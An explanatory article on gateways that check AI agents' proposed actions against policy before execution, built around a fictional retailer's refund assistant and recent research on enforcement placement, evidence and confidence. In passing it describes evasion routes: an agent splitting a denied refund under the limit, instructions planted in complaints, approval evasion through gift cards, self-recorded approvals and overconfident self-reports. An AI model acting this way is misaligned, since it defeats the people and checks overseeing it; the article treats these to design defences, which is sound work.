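# Gateways between AI recommendations and execution: policy checks, evidence, reversibility, logging and human responsibility

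## What stands between an AI recommendation and its execution

A gateway between AI recommendations and execution is software that checks an action proposed by an AI system against an organisation's rules, then allows it, refuses it, or holds it for a person to decide. The need for gateways grew as companies connected language models to working systems. Someone who reads a model's answer can judge it before acting on it, but that check disappears when the model can change a customer record or send a payment itself, so another has to replace it. *From Guardrails to Governance* (Parwani, 2026), written by a product head in AI security, describes this as a shift from asking what a system said to asking what it did.

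Long before AI agents, organisations kept authorisation rules outside their applications and had a separate program evaluate them. The XACML standard of 2005 gave them a language for such rules, and newer languages such as Rego and Cedar serve the same purpose. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) at SuperAgentX AI point out that these tools assume developers have fixed the software's possible paths in advance. An AI agent, meaning a language model that chooses its own steps towards a goal, picks its tools and their order while it runs. Each action therefore has to be checked against the rules as it comes up.

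### The refund example

Later sections return to this fictional example. A retailer runs an AI assistant that reads customers' complaints and recommends refunds, and a payment system pays them. The retailer allows refunds of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day in total. One morning the assistant proposes refunds of $180, $1,800 and $6,200. The two limits are sample figures from *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), which presents a specification for checking agents' actions before they run. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops and operates the software he evaluates in the paper.

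### Four steps that can collapse into one

In the case of the $180 refund, the customer says the parcel never arrived. The assistant predicts that the parcel is probably lost and recommends a refund. Someone with authority over the retailer's money then decides whether to accept the recommendation. If they accept it, the payment system executes the decision by moving the money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) keeps prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separate throughout, and describes the distinction as its own working vocabulary, not based on an established taxonomy.

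It is a useful vocabulary because each step can fail while the others hold. The parcel may well be lost and a refund still be the wrong remedy, if the retailer's terms promise a replacement. Or the recommendation and the decision may both be right and the payment system pays twice. (A different party may also have to answer for each step, which the section on responsibility takes up.)

The steps merge when nobody does anything distinct at the third one. Darapaneni and colleagues cite the *SCHUFA* ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, about a German credit agency. On their reading, the agency's score counted as the decision because the lender adopted it without adding any judgement. The retailer's developers could produce the same result with a few lines of code that send the assistant's output directly to the payment system. "Refund $6,200" would then be both a recommendation and a payment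 instruction. If anyone made a decision, it was the developers when they connected the two systems, in effect approving every future refund without having seen one.

A gateway restores the third step, and it is needed before the assistant pays even when the assistant reports high confidence. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) models an organisation in which the AI system supplies evidence, a candidate recommendation and a confidence score, while a separate policy sets how much influence they get. Confidence is not enough in that model, because a confident system may be unreliable, and even a reliable system may lack authority over the case at hand. If the retailer's assistant were right about lost parcels 99 times in 100, its accuracy would still not settle whether it may spend $6,200.

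### One proposal through the gateway

Before software can check a recommendation, it has to be turned into a proposal, which is a structured request that names the action, its target, its parameters and the requester, with supporting evidence attached. The enforcement point holds the action and sends the proposal to the policy engine, which checks it against the rules and returns a decision. The enforcement point then carries out that decision. If the action is allowed, the proposal goes to the execution system, here the payment system. Whatever the decision, an entry is added to the log.

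Judging a recommendation and enforcing that judgment are separate functions, and a company can have the first without the second. An opinion article from ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, describes companies that can score risk and detect anomalies but whose workflows continue regardless, because there is no enforcement point in the live path. The article places most enterprise deployments in this position but gives no figures. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) draws a related distinction between supervised execution, in which an organisation checks whether an output is acceptable, and governed execution, in which nothing runs unless the check permits it. Supervision can fail when an ordinary defect leaves a path unchecked. The next section covers where the enforcement point must sit to close such paths.

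Uchibeke writes the gateway's work as a function:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the proposed action with its parameters and context. P is the agent's "passport", a signed credential that lists what the agent may do and within what limits. Π is the set of written rules for that kind of action. The function returns D, a decision to allow, deny or escalate, and L, a signed log entry.

The algorithm behind the function makes its checks in a fixed order. It first denies the action if the passport is not active, if the passport does not list this kind of action, if no rules exist for it, or if nobody has verified the agent's identity to the level the rules require. It then tests the action against the rules one at a time and denies it if it breaks any of them. If the action passes every check, the algorithm escalates it when a person must approve it and otherwise allows it.

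Of the three proposed refunds, the engine denies the $6,200 one because it exceeds the $5,000 limit. The $180 refund breaks no rule and goes through. If the retailer also wants a person to look at refunds as large as $1,800, the engine escalates the third, and the enforcement point holds it until a named person approves or rejects it.

The gateway applies its deny rules first, so no approver ever sees the $6,200 refund, and a manager who wants to pay it has to change the limit or pay outside the gateway. The approval setting in the published algorithm applies to the whole passport, so it would also send the $180 refund to a person. To avoid this, the retailer needs a condition on the amount. Uchibeke's reference software does not yet implement escalation, so organisations that want it currently build it into the surrounding application.

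*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway with much the same parts, running on a separate machine from the agent. It first verifies a keyed checksum on the user's message to establish who sent it. It then checks the policy, which lists the roles that may use each tool. The shipped configuration denies any tool that the policy does not mention. The gateway also counts the calls it allows and, once a tool passes its limit for the period, denies further calls to it. It logs every decision, including refusals.

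### Variations on the three decisions

Gateway designs use different sets of decisions. In the architecture that Raghav and colleagues propose, the engine returns a decision with a set of obligations, which can include human approval, a notification or an audit record. The ISACA article adds "constrain", which lets an action continue in a reduced form, such as with some fields masked. This makes sense for reading data but is awkward for payments, because a gateway that reduces a $6,200 refund to $5,000 would be issuing a refund nobody proposed. It seems cleaner to treat the smaller refund as a new proposal, so that the gateway needs only allow, deny and escalate.

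Designers must also choose what happens after a gateway denies an action. In *Sapien* (2026), a language model writes a new policy for each task, and a policy engine enforces it. When the engine blocks an action, it returns the refusal to the agent, which can then correct itself without human involvement. Uchibeke's engine likewise returns a reason code and a readable explanation. This saves people a lot of work, but it can also show the agent which limit it hit. An assistant that learns its $6,200 refund exceeded a $5,000 per-refund limit could propose two refunds of $3,100 instead. Uchibeke acknowledges that because his engine evaluates each call independently, a series of permitted payments can add up to an amount it would block as a single payment.

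### Tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

When the AI system is an agent, the proposal is a tool call, a structured request the model writes to run a named function with specific parameters. Other software has to read the request and call the function, so a gateway can intercept the request before the function runs.

Many agents send their tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared message format that the AI company Anthropic released as open source in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard and describes the path a request follows. The user's application passes a request to the model, which formulates the action to be taken. An MCP client turns this into a protocol message and sends it to an MCP server, which matches it to a tool. The tool carries out the action, and the result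 returns by the same path.

The project behind the protocol, Model Context Protocol (2026), published a new version on 28 July. Under that version the $1,800 refund would look roughly like this, with some required fields left out:

```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "issue_refund",
            "arguments": {"order": "A-20417",
                          "amount": 1800,
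                          "currency": "USD",
                          "reason_code": "not_received"}}}
```

The new version requires the two header lines at the top so that a gateway can route and authorise requests without reading the body. These lines contain only the method and the tool's name, so a gateway that checks only them can distinguish a refund from a search, but not a $180 refund from a $6,200 one. The retailer's gateway therefore has to read the arguments as well.

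Two other changes in that version affect gateways. The protocol no longer keeps sessions, so a gateway that enforces a limit of $25,000 a day must store the running total itself. A server can also now answer a call with "input_required" and a list of what it needs, such as a confirmation. The client then repeats the original call with the answers attached. An escalation could use this exchange, but the answer reaches the server through the client, and the message format alone does not prove that a person with the right authority gave it.

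The Model Context Protocol (MCP) carries a model's proposals, but whoever builds the system has to arrange for them to be judged. Its specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own. It recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call, and it does not prescribe how to arrange this. In May 2026 the NSA found that authorisation in MCP was optional, that some implementations had no way to codify approvals, and that many kept minimal logs or none. The July version tightened the checks on where a client's credentials come from, which helps control who may connect to a server, but a retailer still has to enforce its own limit on refunds.

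### Gateways, filters and sandboxes that do other jobs

Several other controls also sit between a user and an effect in the world, and vendors sell some of them under nearly the same name. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes that a check's position determines which operations it can inspect and which effects it can block, so position is a good way to sort these controls.

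Many products called "AI gateways" sit between an application and the companies that supply its models. They choose which model receives a prompt, store repeated answers, track usage and cost, and screen prompts and responses. If a model recommends a refund, for example, the retailer's software issues it later over a connection to the payment system, which may not pass through the gateway.

Filters on a model's text, often called guardrails, have a similar limit. They catch abusive language, leaked secrets, or prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material the model will read). "This customer is due a refund of $6,200" contains none of these. Parwani argues that a control over actions has to check which tools an agent can reach, which operations it may perform with them, what range each parameter may take, and under what conditions the action may run. Text filters still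 help the retailer, since a customer's complaint is an obvious place to hide an instruction, but they do not replace a spending limit.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. Uchibeke contrasts it with a policy check through a hypothetical case, in which an agent with a limit of $100 per transaction attempts a $500 charge over a permitted connection. The sandbox allows the charge because the agent may use that connection, while the policy check denies it because of the amount. Uchibeke has an interest in that conclusion and offers no experiment to support it, but the reasoning holds for any sandbox that does not examine amounts. His policy check also has limits, since it cannot stop a permitted action from having unintended side effects or contain code that attacks the operating system. He treats the two together as the minimum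 for agents that handle money, data or code.

Vendors increasingly bundle these controls. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, Google Cloud says that its remote MCP servers include fine-grained authorisation, audit logging and Model Armor, a product meant to reduce prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data. A buyer therefore learns little from the product's name. The retailer needs to find out whether the software can hold a particular refund because of its amount until a decision is made.

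## Placing the gateway so that actions cannot go round it

A gateway's rules apply only to the actions that reach it. If the retailer's assistant can also pay refunds over a second connection, the $5,000 limit does not apply to those refunds. Computer security researchers faced the same problem in the early 1970s and addressed it with the reference monitor, a component that stands between programs and the resources they use and allows or refuses each access. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson set three requirements for it: the system must invoke the monitor every time, programs must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test in full.

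### What the three requirements ask of a gateway

Checking every action is probably the hardest of these requirements for a gateway to meet. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes compliance as voluntary when the agent calls the policy engine itself and could skip the call, and as enforced when no action can run without passing the engine. It counts only enforced compliance as governance. The paper's example is a product from Kyvvu, with which Kaptein and Khan list an affiliation, and in that product "agents call the engine before each step". Whether this meets the paper's own standard depends on what triggers the call. If code in the agent framework makes the call before every tool runs, the model cannot skip it. If the model has to choose to make the call, an instruction hidden in a customer's complaint could stop it from doing so. *Authorization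 Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found no protocol or compliance requirement that sends every tool call in every framework through an independent check.

Tamper resistance has to cover the gateway's rules, running totals and log as well as its program. A $5,000 limit does not constrain an assistant that can edit the file where the limit is stored. Checks that run inside the agent's own process do not meet this requirement, and Kaptein and colleagues class them as self-regulation. To detect altered agents, their design also stores a hash of each agent's registered definition, a short fingerprint that changes with any edit, and compares it with the running agent when a task starts. An altered gateway is more dangerous because it could approve any action. Kaptein and colleagues note this danger but do not solve it.

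A monitor is harder to keep small when it is given more context. Kaptein and colleagues require every policy to be deterministic, so that an auditor who feeds in the recorded inputs gets the recorded decision. They expect that most of the rules an organisation wants can be reduced to thresholds on a few stored values, such as whether somebody has approved the action or how many steps the agent has taken. A gateway that uses only such rules can stay small. One that uses a language model to decide cannot meet the size requirement, because nobody can test a language model in full.

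### Four places to intercept a refund

Kaptein and colleagues write a policy as a function, which helps in comparing places to intercept:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is the list of steps it has taken so far, s\* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is the set of facts the engine keeps across all agents, such as the day's refund total. The policy returns the probability that the action would violate it, though most practical policies return only 0 or 1. Ordinary access control uses only A and the type of action. The gateway's position determines which of the other inputs it can get.

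Surapani and colleagues compare six positions for the gateway, and the retailer would mainly choose between those below. The researchers group API gateways (checkpoints for web requests to a service) with proxies in front of tool servers, but the two handle different traffic.

| Place | What the check can inspect | What it misses | Whom the retailer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the agent framework | The complaint the assistant read, its earlier steps, the proposed refund | Refunds sent by any program outside the framework | The framework's developers, and all other code in the agent's process |
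| Proxy before the tool server | The tool's name, its arguments, the caller's token | What the assistant read beforehand, unless the framework forwards it; calls that skip the tool server | The proxy's operator, and the tool server, which may do more than its description states |
| API gateway before the payment system | Every web request on that route, with its amount and credential, whichever program sent it | The task behind the request; requests that arrive by another route | The gateway's operator, and the network staff who close the other routes |
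| The payment system itself | The refund about to run and the order's payment history | The person or task behind the refund, if the request carries only a shared credential | The payment system's provider |

Suppose a complaint contains a planted instruction that leads the assistant to propose the $1,800 refund. A hook in the framework can take into account that the assistant has just read text from a stranger, but the payment system receives only a well-formed request from a known client, within the limit. Now suppose a developer has left a test script running that pays refunds directly. The hook never runs, because the script is not part of the agent, but the payment system can check the script's refund like any other.

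Surapani and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which a check placed closer to the model has more of the task's context but less power to stop the action. They recommend checks at several layers. Their comparison is based on a literature review and rates delay only in words such as "low" and "moderate", so it is more useful for choosing a design than for predicting how one will perform. A workable rule for the retailer is to enforce each limit at the last point that still has the information needed to check it. The payment system has the amount, so the $5,000 limit belongs there or just in front of it. A rule about refunds that follow suspicious text has to run in the framework, where it is less able to stop a refund.

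### One decision, several enforcement points

When several layers check an agent's actions, each may decide on partial information. For example, the data system may allow an agent to read a confidential document, and the network may then allow it to email someone outside the company, although nobody has approved the combination. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) addresses this by separating the decision from its enforcement. A "reasoning plane" makes a single decision using the agent's plan, the session history, and the chain of people and agents on whose behalf it acts. The network, identity, endpoint and data planes, which are security systems most companies already run, then enforce it.

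For the $1,800 refund, the network plane would permit a connection to the payment system, and the identity plane would issue a short-lived credential for this refund. The endpoint plane would check the machine the assistant runs on, and the data plane would limit the assistant to this customer's order. Each plane reports whether it succeeded, and the action stops if any plane it must wait for fails.

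Tallam identifies seven points in an agent's loop where the system can intervene, from when the agent forms a plan to when the log entry is sealed. The most important for placement is "action commit", when the call leaves the system and takes effect. The system can block a refund until then, but afterwards someone has to get the money back.

The evidence for this architecture is limited so far. Tallam built the core of the policy engine and measured decision times in single-digit microseconds, but has not tested the full system with live agents or formally proved the correctness properties he argues for. The design also depends heavily on the reasoning plane, but is not meant to protect against that plane being compromised. A component that tracks plans, sessions and delegation chains will be harder to verify than one that compares an amount with a limit.

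### Keeping the payment credential away from the assistant

If the assistant's process holds the key to the payment system, it can bypass the gateway through any other network route to that system. When only the gateway holds the key, the payment system rejects a refund sent by another route because the request lacks a credential. The payment system then enforces the "always invoked" property on each request, so the property doesn't depend on the network being configured correctly.

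In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The paper describes a scenario similar to the retailer's, in which an organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up accounts. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component and can call sensitive account functions because the agent keeps relying on cached permissions. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

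Under the guidance, developers should give each agent its own cryptographic identity, with its own keys or certificates. Operators should keep a registry of trusted agents, refuse any agent or key not in it, and periodically compare it with the agents that are running. Each agent should have only the minimum access its task needs, through credentials that expire when the job is complete. High-impact actions should require just-in-time credentials, which the agent receives only when it needs to take such an action. Agents must not be able to change their own privileges. An agent should prove its identity again before every privileged call, and a central policy decision point (another name for the policy engine) should verify identity and authorisation for each request.

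The agencies do not measure how much any of these steps helps. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and a retailer would find it hard to classify a $5,000 refund as one.

Moving the credential into the gateway does not by itself stop users from acting through an assistant that has more authority than they do. Suppose a support worker who may refund up to $500 asks the assistant, which may refund up to $5,000, to refund $1,800. A gateway that checks only the assistant's limit will allow it. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has less. The agencies warn that the resulting log entries look legitimate because the action ran under a trusted identity. Tallam proposes computing the authority for each action as the intersection of what everyone in the chain may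 do. In this example the limit would be $500, so the gateway would refuse the refund.

The gateway can do this only if the request includes the worker's identity as well as the assistant's. Surapani and colleagues report that the agent services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can restrict which tools or services an agent uses, but that the service being called receives the agent's identity without the limits on what the person it acts for may do.

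### Agents that can run code

Giving an agent a tool that runs code weakens interception in two ways. The code may connect to a service directly, bypassing the hook or proxy. Or a script that issues forty refunds may pass through the gateway as a single step, so the policy engine never checks each refund separately. Kaptein and colleagues therefore treat enforcement as an architectural assumption that holds only while the agent stays inside the governed environment.

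Withholding the payment credential deals with much of the first problem, and a sandbox whose only route to the payment system runs through the gateway deals with more of it. For the second, Kaptein and colleagues suggest sandboxes that expose a script's individual system calls as steps for the engine to check, though they regard connecting such a sandbox to the engine as an unsolved engineering problem. A refund assistant probably doesn't need to run code, so the retailer can leave that tool out.

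### Checking before execution and reviewing logs afterwards

A gateway can stop a refund because it checks the refund before it runs. A program that reads the logs an hour later can only report the refund, though the report may still help someone recover the money or tighten the rules. Kaptein and colleagues call these prospective and retrospective modes and treat the second as a fallback. The two work well together because the gateway can refuse to start an agent's next task if the logs show that the agent's behaviour has changed.

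They describe log review as the only option when an organisation does not control the environment the agent runs in, for example when it rents an agent from a supplier that provides logs but no way to intercept actions. That seems too pessimistic for the retailer, which can still check refunds before they reach its own payment system, even if a supplier runs the assistant. It can't see the agent's earlier steps (P in the formula), but it still has the amount and the order. It has to rely on logs alone only when the supplier controls both the agent and the system that carries out the action, as when a rented agent sends emails from the supplier's own mail service.

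### Tying a decision to one exact request

Even a gateway that sees every refund can fail if what runs differs from what it approved. Something may change the amount between the decision and the payment, or send an approved refund twice. To prevent this, the gateway can attach a signed decision to the request. For the $1,800 refund it might contain:

```
decision:      allow
request_hash:  SHA-256 of the action and all its parameters
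expires:       10:05:00
use_id:        one random number, accepted once
signature:     made with the gateway's private key
```

The gateway writes the parameters in a fixed order and format, because "1800" and "1800.00" would otherwise produce different hashes. It then computes the hash and signs the whole record. Before paying, the payment system computes the hash again from the request it received. If someone has changed the amount to $1,900 or substituted another order number, the hashes differ and the payment system refuses the request. It also refuses if the signature is invalid, the approval has expired or it has already accepted that use number. The payment system needs only the gateway's public key to check the signature, so it cannot forge approvals.

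The agencies ask for parts of this arrangement: cryptographic signatures on authorised commands, and integrity and freshness checks on messages. Accepting each decision only once does not by itself prevent a double payment. If the payment system pays but its reply is lost, the enforcement point cannot tell whether the money moved. If it then obtains a new decision and tries again, the customer may receive $3,600. The payment system should therefore store the result with the use number and answer a repeated request with that result instead of paying again.

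A hash ties the approval to one exact request, but circumstances can change between approval and payment. For example, an employee may refund the same order by hand. A short expiry on the approval leaves less time for this to happen, but the payment system still has to check the order's history at the moment it pays.

Tallam points out that if a rule requires a manager's approval for the action "issue_refund", an assistant that can also issue gift cards can use one to give the customer $1,800 without approval. He calls this approval evasion and would attach the rule to the underlying capability, in this case giving company money to a customer. Approval rules should therefore cover every action that uses the capability, but each approval should cover only the exact request the manager reviewed.

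### When the gateway is unavailable

If every action must pass through the gateway, a failure there can stop every action. When the enforcement point fails, it can either refuse everything (fail-closed) or let actions through unchecked (fail-open). Fail-closed is clearly better for refunds. An hour's delay would annoy a customer waiting for $180, but an hour of unchecked refunds could cost the retailer far more, and an attacker who knew about the gap would have a reason to cause the outage. Kaptein and colleagues consider fail-closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires governance guarantees. They recommend spare capacity, health monitoring and timeouts that block the action. In Tallam's design, an action also does not proceed if a required plane cannot confirm its part.

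Refusing an action is safe only when doing nothing is safe. For example, an AI system at an industrial plant might propose closing a gas valve after a sensor detects a leak. If the gateway is down and the enforcement point refuses the action, gas keeps escaping. Letting every action through while the gateway is down would also be reckless, because the same system may be able to open valves.

A better design gives the valve controller a short list of actions, such as closing this valve, that it will accept without a gateway decision. The plant's engineers approve the list in advance, and the controller records each use and alerts an operator. An attacker could still halt production by closing the valve, so the list should contain only actions whose worst misuse the plant can tolerate. Where a leak could kill someone, a conventional safety interlock should close the valve without waiting for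 the AI system or its gateway.

### The delay budget and cached decisions

Checking every action takes time. At a measured 53 milliseconds per check (the source is in the section on written rules), an agent that makes 50 calls one after another waits an extra 2.65 seconds. Tallam says agents' actions take from about 100 milliseconds to several seconds. The checks would add less than 3 per cent to the task's duration if each call took two seconds, but more than 50 per cent if each took 100 milliseconds.

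Applying the rules probably accounts for little of the delay, since Tallam measured it in microseconds. He estimates that a network check takes less than a millisecond and an identity check tens of milliseconds, while detailed classification of data can take seconds. He therefore lets low-stakes actions proceed while a slow check finishes and undoes them if it fails, which suits an internal note better than a payment.

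Designers can also give simple actions a faster path. Suppose 45 of the 50 calls only look up orders and go through a local check that takes 1 millisecond, while the other five issue refunds and get the full check. The total delay falls from 2.65 seconds to 0.31 seconds. The gateway still needs to record lookups, because reading a customer's data may rule out sending an email later. Kaptein and colleagues limit the computation this takes by updating a few stored values after each step instead of re-examining the whole history.

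They save more time by running some checks once, when a task starts. Three of their eight example policies work this way, including a rule that limits agents to permitted hours. With that rule, the risk is that a task started five minutes before the permitted hours end passes the check and can then run all evening.

Reusing an earlier "allow" carries the same risk, and the agencies warn that attackers can exploit such stale decisions. They can also do damage without an attacker. If the gateway approves a refund of $1,800 and reuses that answer for similar ones, the fourteenth refund brings the day's total to $25,200, over the $25,000 limit. The retailer can safely cache the text of its rules if the gateway detects when they change, but the gateway has to make a new decision for each refund.

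Fresh decisions can still go wrong when they happen at the same time. If $24,000 has already been paid out, the gateway may check two $900 refunds against that same total and approve both, bringing the total to $25,800 and exceeding the daily limit. Kyvvu's shared record updates with a slight delay, and Kaptein and colleagues concede that it may miss violations when many agents act at once. To enforce the daily limit, the gateway has to check the total and reserve the amount in one indivisible operation, then release the reservation if the payment fails.

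## Deciding what evidence a proposal must bring

A gateway that checks every refund can still approve the wrong ones if the proposals contain too little information. "Refund $1,800 on order A-20417" is enough to check the amount against the $5,000 limit, but not to confirm that the parcel went missing or that nobody has already refunded the order.

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, use a refund to explain why a correct result is not enough. A customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. The agent looks up charge C1, finds $49.99, and refunds charge C2 for the same amount. If C2 is the duplicate, the agent was lucky, because it never looked at that charge. Under their definition, evidence supports an action only if the agent has established every required fact about that exact charge before acting.

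One study tested five models on 656 cases. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time when they only had to judge whether a described action should go ahead. When they had to gather the evidence and act on it themselves, they completed 47 to 66 per cent of cases, depending on the type of case and the software around the model. The two groups contain different cases, and the second job is harder in several ways, so gathering evidence doesn't explain the whole gap. But many failures began before any action, when agents stopped investigating too early or went ahead without what they needed. The retailer therefore can't design its gateway on the assumption that the assistant has checked anything.

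### What a proposal contains

| Field | In the $1,800 refund | Wrong decision it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Order A-20417 and the charge that paid for it | Refunding a different charge for the same amount |
| Present state | Paid in full, nothing refunded so far | Paying a refund that someone has already paid |
| Exact change | $1,800 back to the card that paid | Sending the money to another card |
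| Reason | Parcel not received | Applying the wrong rule, such as refunding a faulty item without asking for its return |
| Sources | The complaint and the carrier's delivery record | Accepting a claim nobody can trace, or a record about another parcel |
| Requester | The assistant, and the person it acts for | Giving a support worker the assistant's larger limit |
| Authority | The permission that covers this refund, and any approval | Relying on an approval that has lapsed or that nobody gave |

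Published designs use similar lists. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026), for example, defines a proposal by the agent's identity, the operation, the resource, the purpose, the context, the evidence and the time. It has no separate field for present state, though a designer could put that in the context. A separate field seems worthwhile, because the gateway can compare the state the assistant relied on with the real one. If the assistant believed nobody had refunded the order but somebody has, its recommendation rests on old data.

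Authority needs the most detailed breakdown. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) divides it into identity, delegated scope, consent or approval, remaining budget, and whether the permission is still current. The gateway should look up all five. A line in the proposal reading "approved by manager" proves little, because agents often record their own approvals (*Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, 2026).

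### Facts, documents and the assistant's own account

The strongest support for a proposal is evidence the gateway fetches itself. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes a component called an evidence broker that does this for computer networks. For each piece of evidence, the designers specify where to look, the exact query, how to read the result and how recent it must be. The broker builds its records from the results, and nothing the agent writes can create or alter those records. A lookup can still return false information, for example when a driver leaves a parcel at the wrong door and scans it as delivered, but the agent had no chance to influence it.

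Documents the assistant cites are weaker evidence. The gateway should open the stored complaint, because the assistant may misquote it or cite a complaint about another order. Even a genuine complaint proves only that the customer made the claim.

The assistant's explanation and stated confidence are the weakest evidence for a proposal because they come from the assistant that made it. For example, "The parcel is probably lost, 94 per cent confident" adds no fact about the parcel. An explanation may help a person find the relevant records, but it can also sway whoever reads it. Later sections cover what to show an approver and whether to hide explanations from a model judge.

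*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an insurance example of what goes wrong when a system mixes up facts and assertions. A document parser finds three exceptions to the underwriting guidelines in an application, but the agent summarises them as "one material issue" and recommends issuing the policy. If the system keeps only the summary, no later check can discover that two exceptions are missing. The paper's design stores the parser's findings as facts and the agent's summary as an assertion, so that a rule can compare them.

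The labels record where an item came from but don't show whether it is true. According to Bhadane and colleagues, software of this kind can establish whether the required evidence is present, where it came from and whether it agrees with the other records. A person still has to judge whether a well-supported assessment is right.

### Why a confidence threshold should not authorise an action

A rule such as "pay if the assistant is at least 75 per cent confident" is unreliable if the assistant overestimates its chance of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22 per cent of the time predicted 77 per cent on average, which would clear the threshold. Asking after the task did not help much. Estimates made beforehand tended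 to separate successes from failures better, although the difference was not always significant.

Part of the cause may lie inside the models. The experiments in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the inflation to a small set of components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools that retrieve evidence, such as web search, systematically made agents overconfident. A refund assistant that searches order notes and past complaints may have the same problem.

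Correcting the assistant's average confidence would not be enough. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so that claims made at 90 per cent confidence turn out right nine times in ten. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a simple example of why calibration is not sufficient. If the assistant is right on 90 per cent of refunds and reports 90 per cent confidence for every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help the retailer find the 10 per cent it gets wrong.

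*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' confidence scores consistently exceeded their success rates but still helped to rank cases. Training can improve these scores. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that an agent rewarded for confidence that matched its eventual results learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. It did not reliably learn which attempts at the same task would fail, and the clearest results came from two text-based game environments. The retailer could reasonably use low confidence to pick refunds for extra review, but it should never accept high confidence in place of a missing delivery record.

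### Dixon's rule for allotting authority

If the assistant's stated confidence can't set its authority, its record might. Matthew Dixon's *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, published in June 2026, estimates an AI system's reliability from its past results and keeps that estimate separate from the confidence it reports. The organisation then blends the AI system's recommendation with one from an independently validated process, called the reference:

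executed action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The weight α runs from 0, where the organisation ignores the AI system, to 1, where it follows it completely. A policy chooses α by weighing the expected gain against several costs. One of these is α multiplied by a quantity Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

Belief-at-Risk = H × (1 + D) × C

H measures how uncertain the organisation is about the conditions it faces, D measures how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and C is the loss it expects under those beliefs. When Belief-at-Risk rises, giving the AI system authority has a greater downside, so α tends to fall.

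Dixon tested the rule on investment decisions, using simulated markets and a replay of historical market data with stored AI outputs. In one replay test, he raised only the reported confidence, from 0.031 to 0.232, and α stayed at 0.761. In another, he held confidence at 0.626 and improved the AI system's evidence and recommendations, and α rose from 0.262 to 0.761.

The first result follows from Dixon's rule, which does not use confidence on its own to calculate α. He proves that changing confidence alone changes nothing. The test therefore confirms that the software follows the design, but it does not show that ignoring confidence leads to better decisions. In the second test, α rose as the evidence improved, which gave the AI system more authority. Over the same rise, the Sharpe ratio of the blended investments, which measures return relative to volatility, fell from 1.540 to −0.077.

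Dixon also compared his policy with five simpler ones in simulations. His ranked best overall, and a plain confidence threshold came fourth. But half of the ranking came from a governance score that penalises risky delegation, which his policy is designed to limit. On investment performance alone, his policy and the confidence threshold tied. The paper is more persuasive about keeping confidence and reliability separate than about this particular way of basing authority on reliability.

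The blending also doesn't work for refunds. If the assistant recommends $1,800, the reference process recommends $0 and α is 0.761, the formula gives a refund of about $1,370, which is wrong whether or not the parcel arrived. The retailer could still use the underlying idea by sampling past "not received" refunds, checking how many parcels later turned up, and setting the assistant's limits from that error rate.

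### Policy Cards and the evidence their rules need

A gateway can require evidence only if someone has written down which evidence each action needs. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file for this. Each rule in a card specifies an actor, an action, a resource and a condition, and whether the action is allowed, denied or escalated. It can also list the evidence required.

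In Mavračić's banking example, an agent proposes a payment with a risk score of 0.75. The rule that allows payments requires a score below 0.70, so it does not apply. Another rule escalates any payment with a score of 0.70 or more, and a supervisor has to approve it before the money moves.

The card is stricter about identity checks. It denies a transfer if the field for the bank's "know your customer" check has any value other than "PASS", however small the payment and however low its risk score. If such a transfer goes through anyway, the card classes it as a critical failure that triggers an immediate review.

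In the medical example, an assistant suggests how urgently a patient needs care. It may make a routine suggestion only if the patient's vital signs are present, the risk level is below 0.6, the assistant's confidence is at least 0.8, and there are no warning symptoms. If any vital sign is missing, the card sends the case to clinical staff. In the bank example, missing evidence leads to a refusal instead. The difference makes sense because a payment can usually wait, but a sick patient may not be able to.

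The printed payment rules compare the risk score with 0.70 but don't cover a missing score. If a payment has no score but is otherwise in order, none of these rules clearly applies, and the outcome depends on the gateway's default. The medical card avoids this gap by counting missing vital signs, so their absence triggers a rule. The payment rules also don't specify who calculates the score. A gateway should get it from the bank's fraud system, because an agent that supplies its own score could report one just below 0.70.

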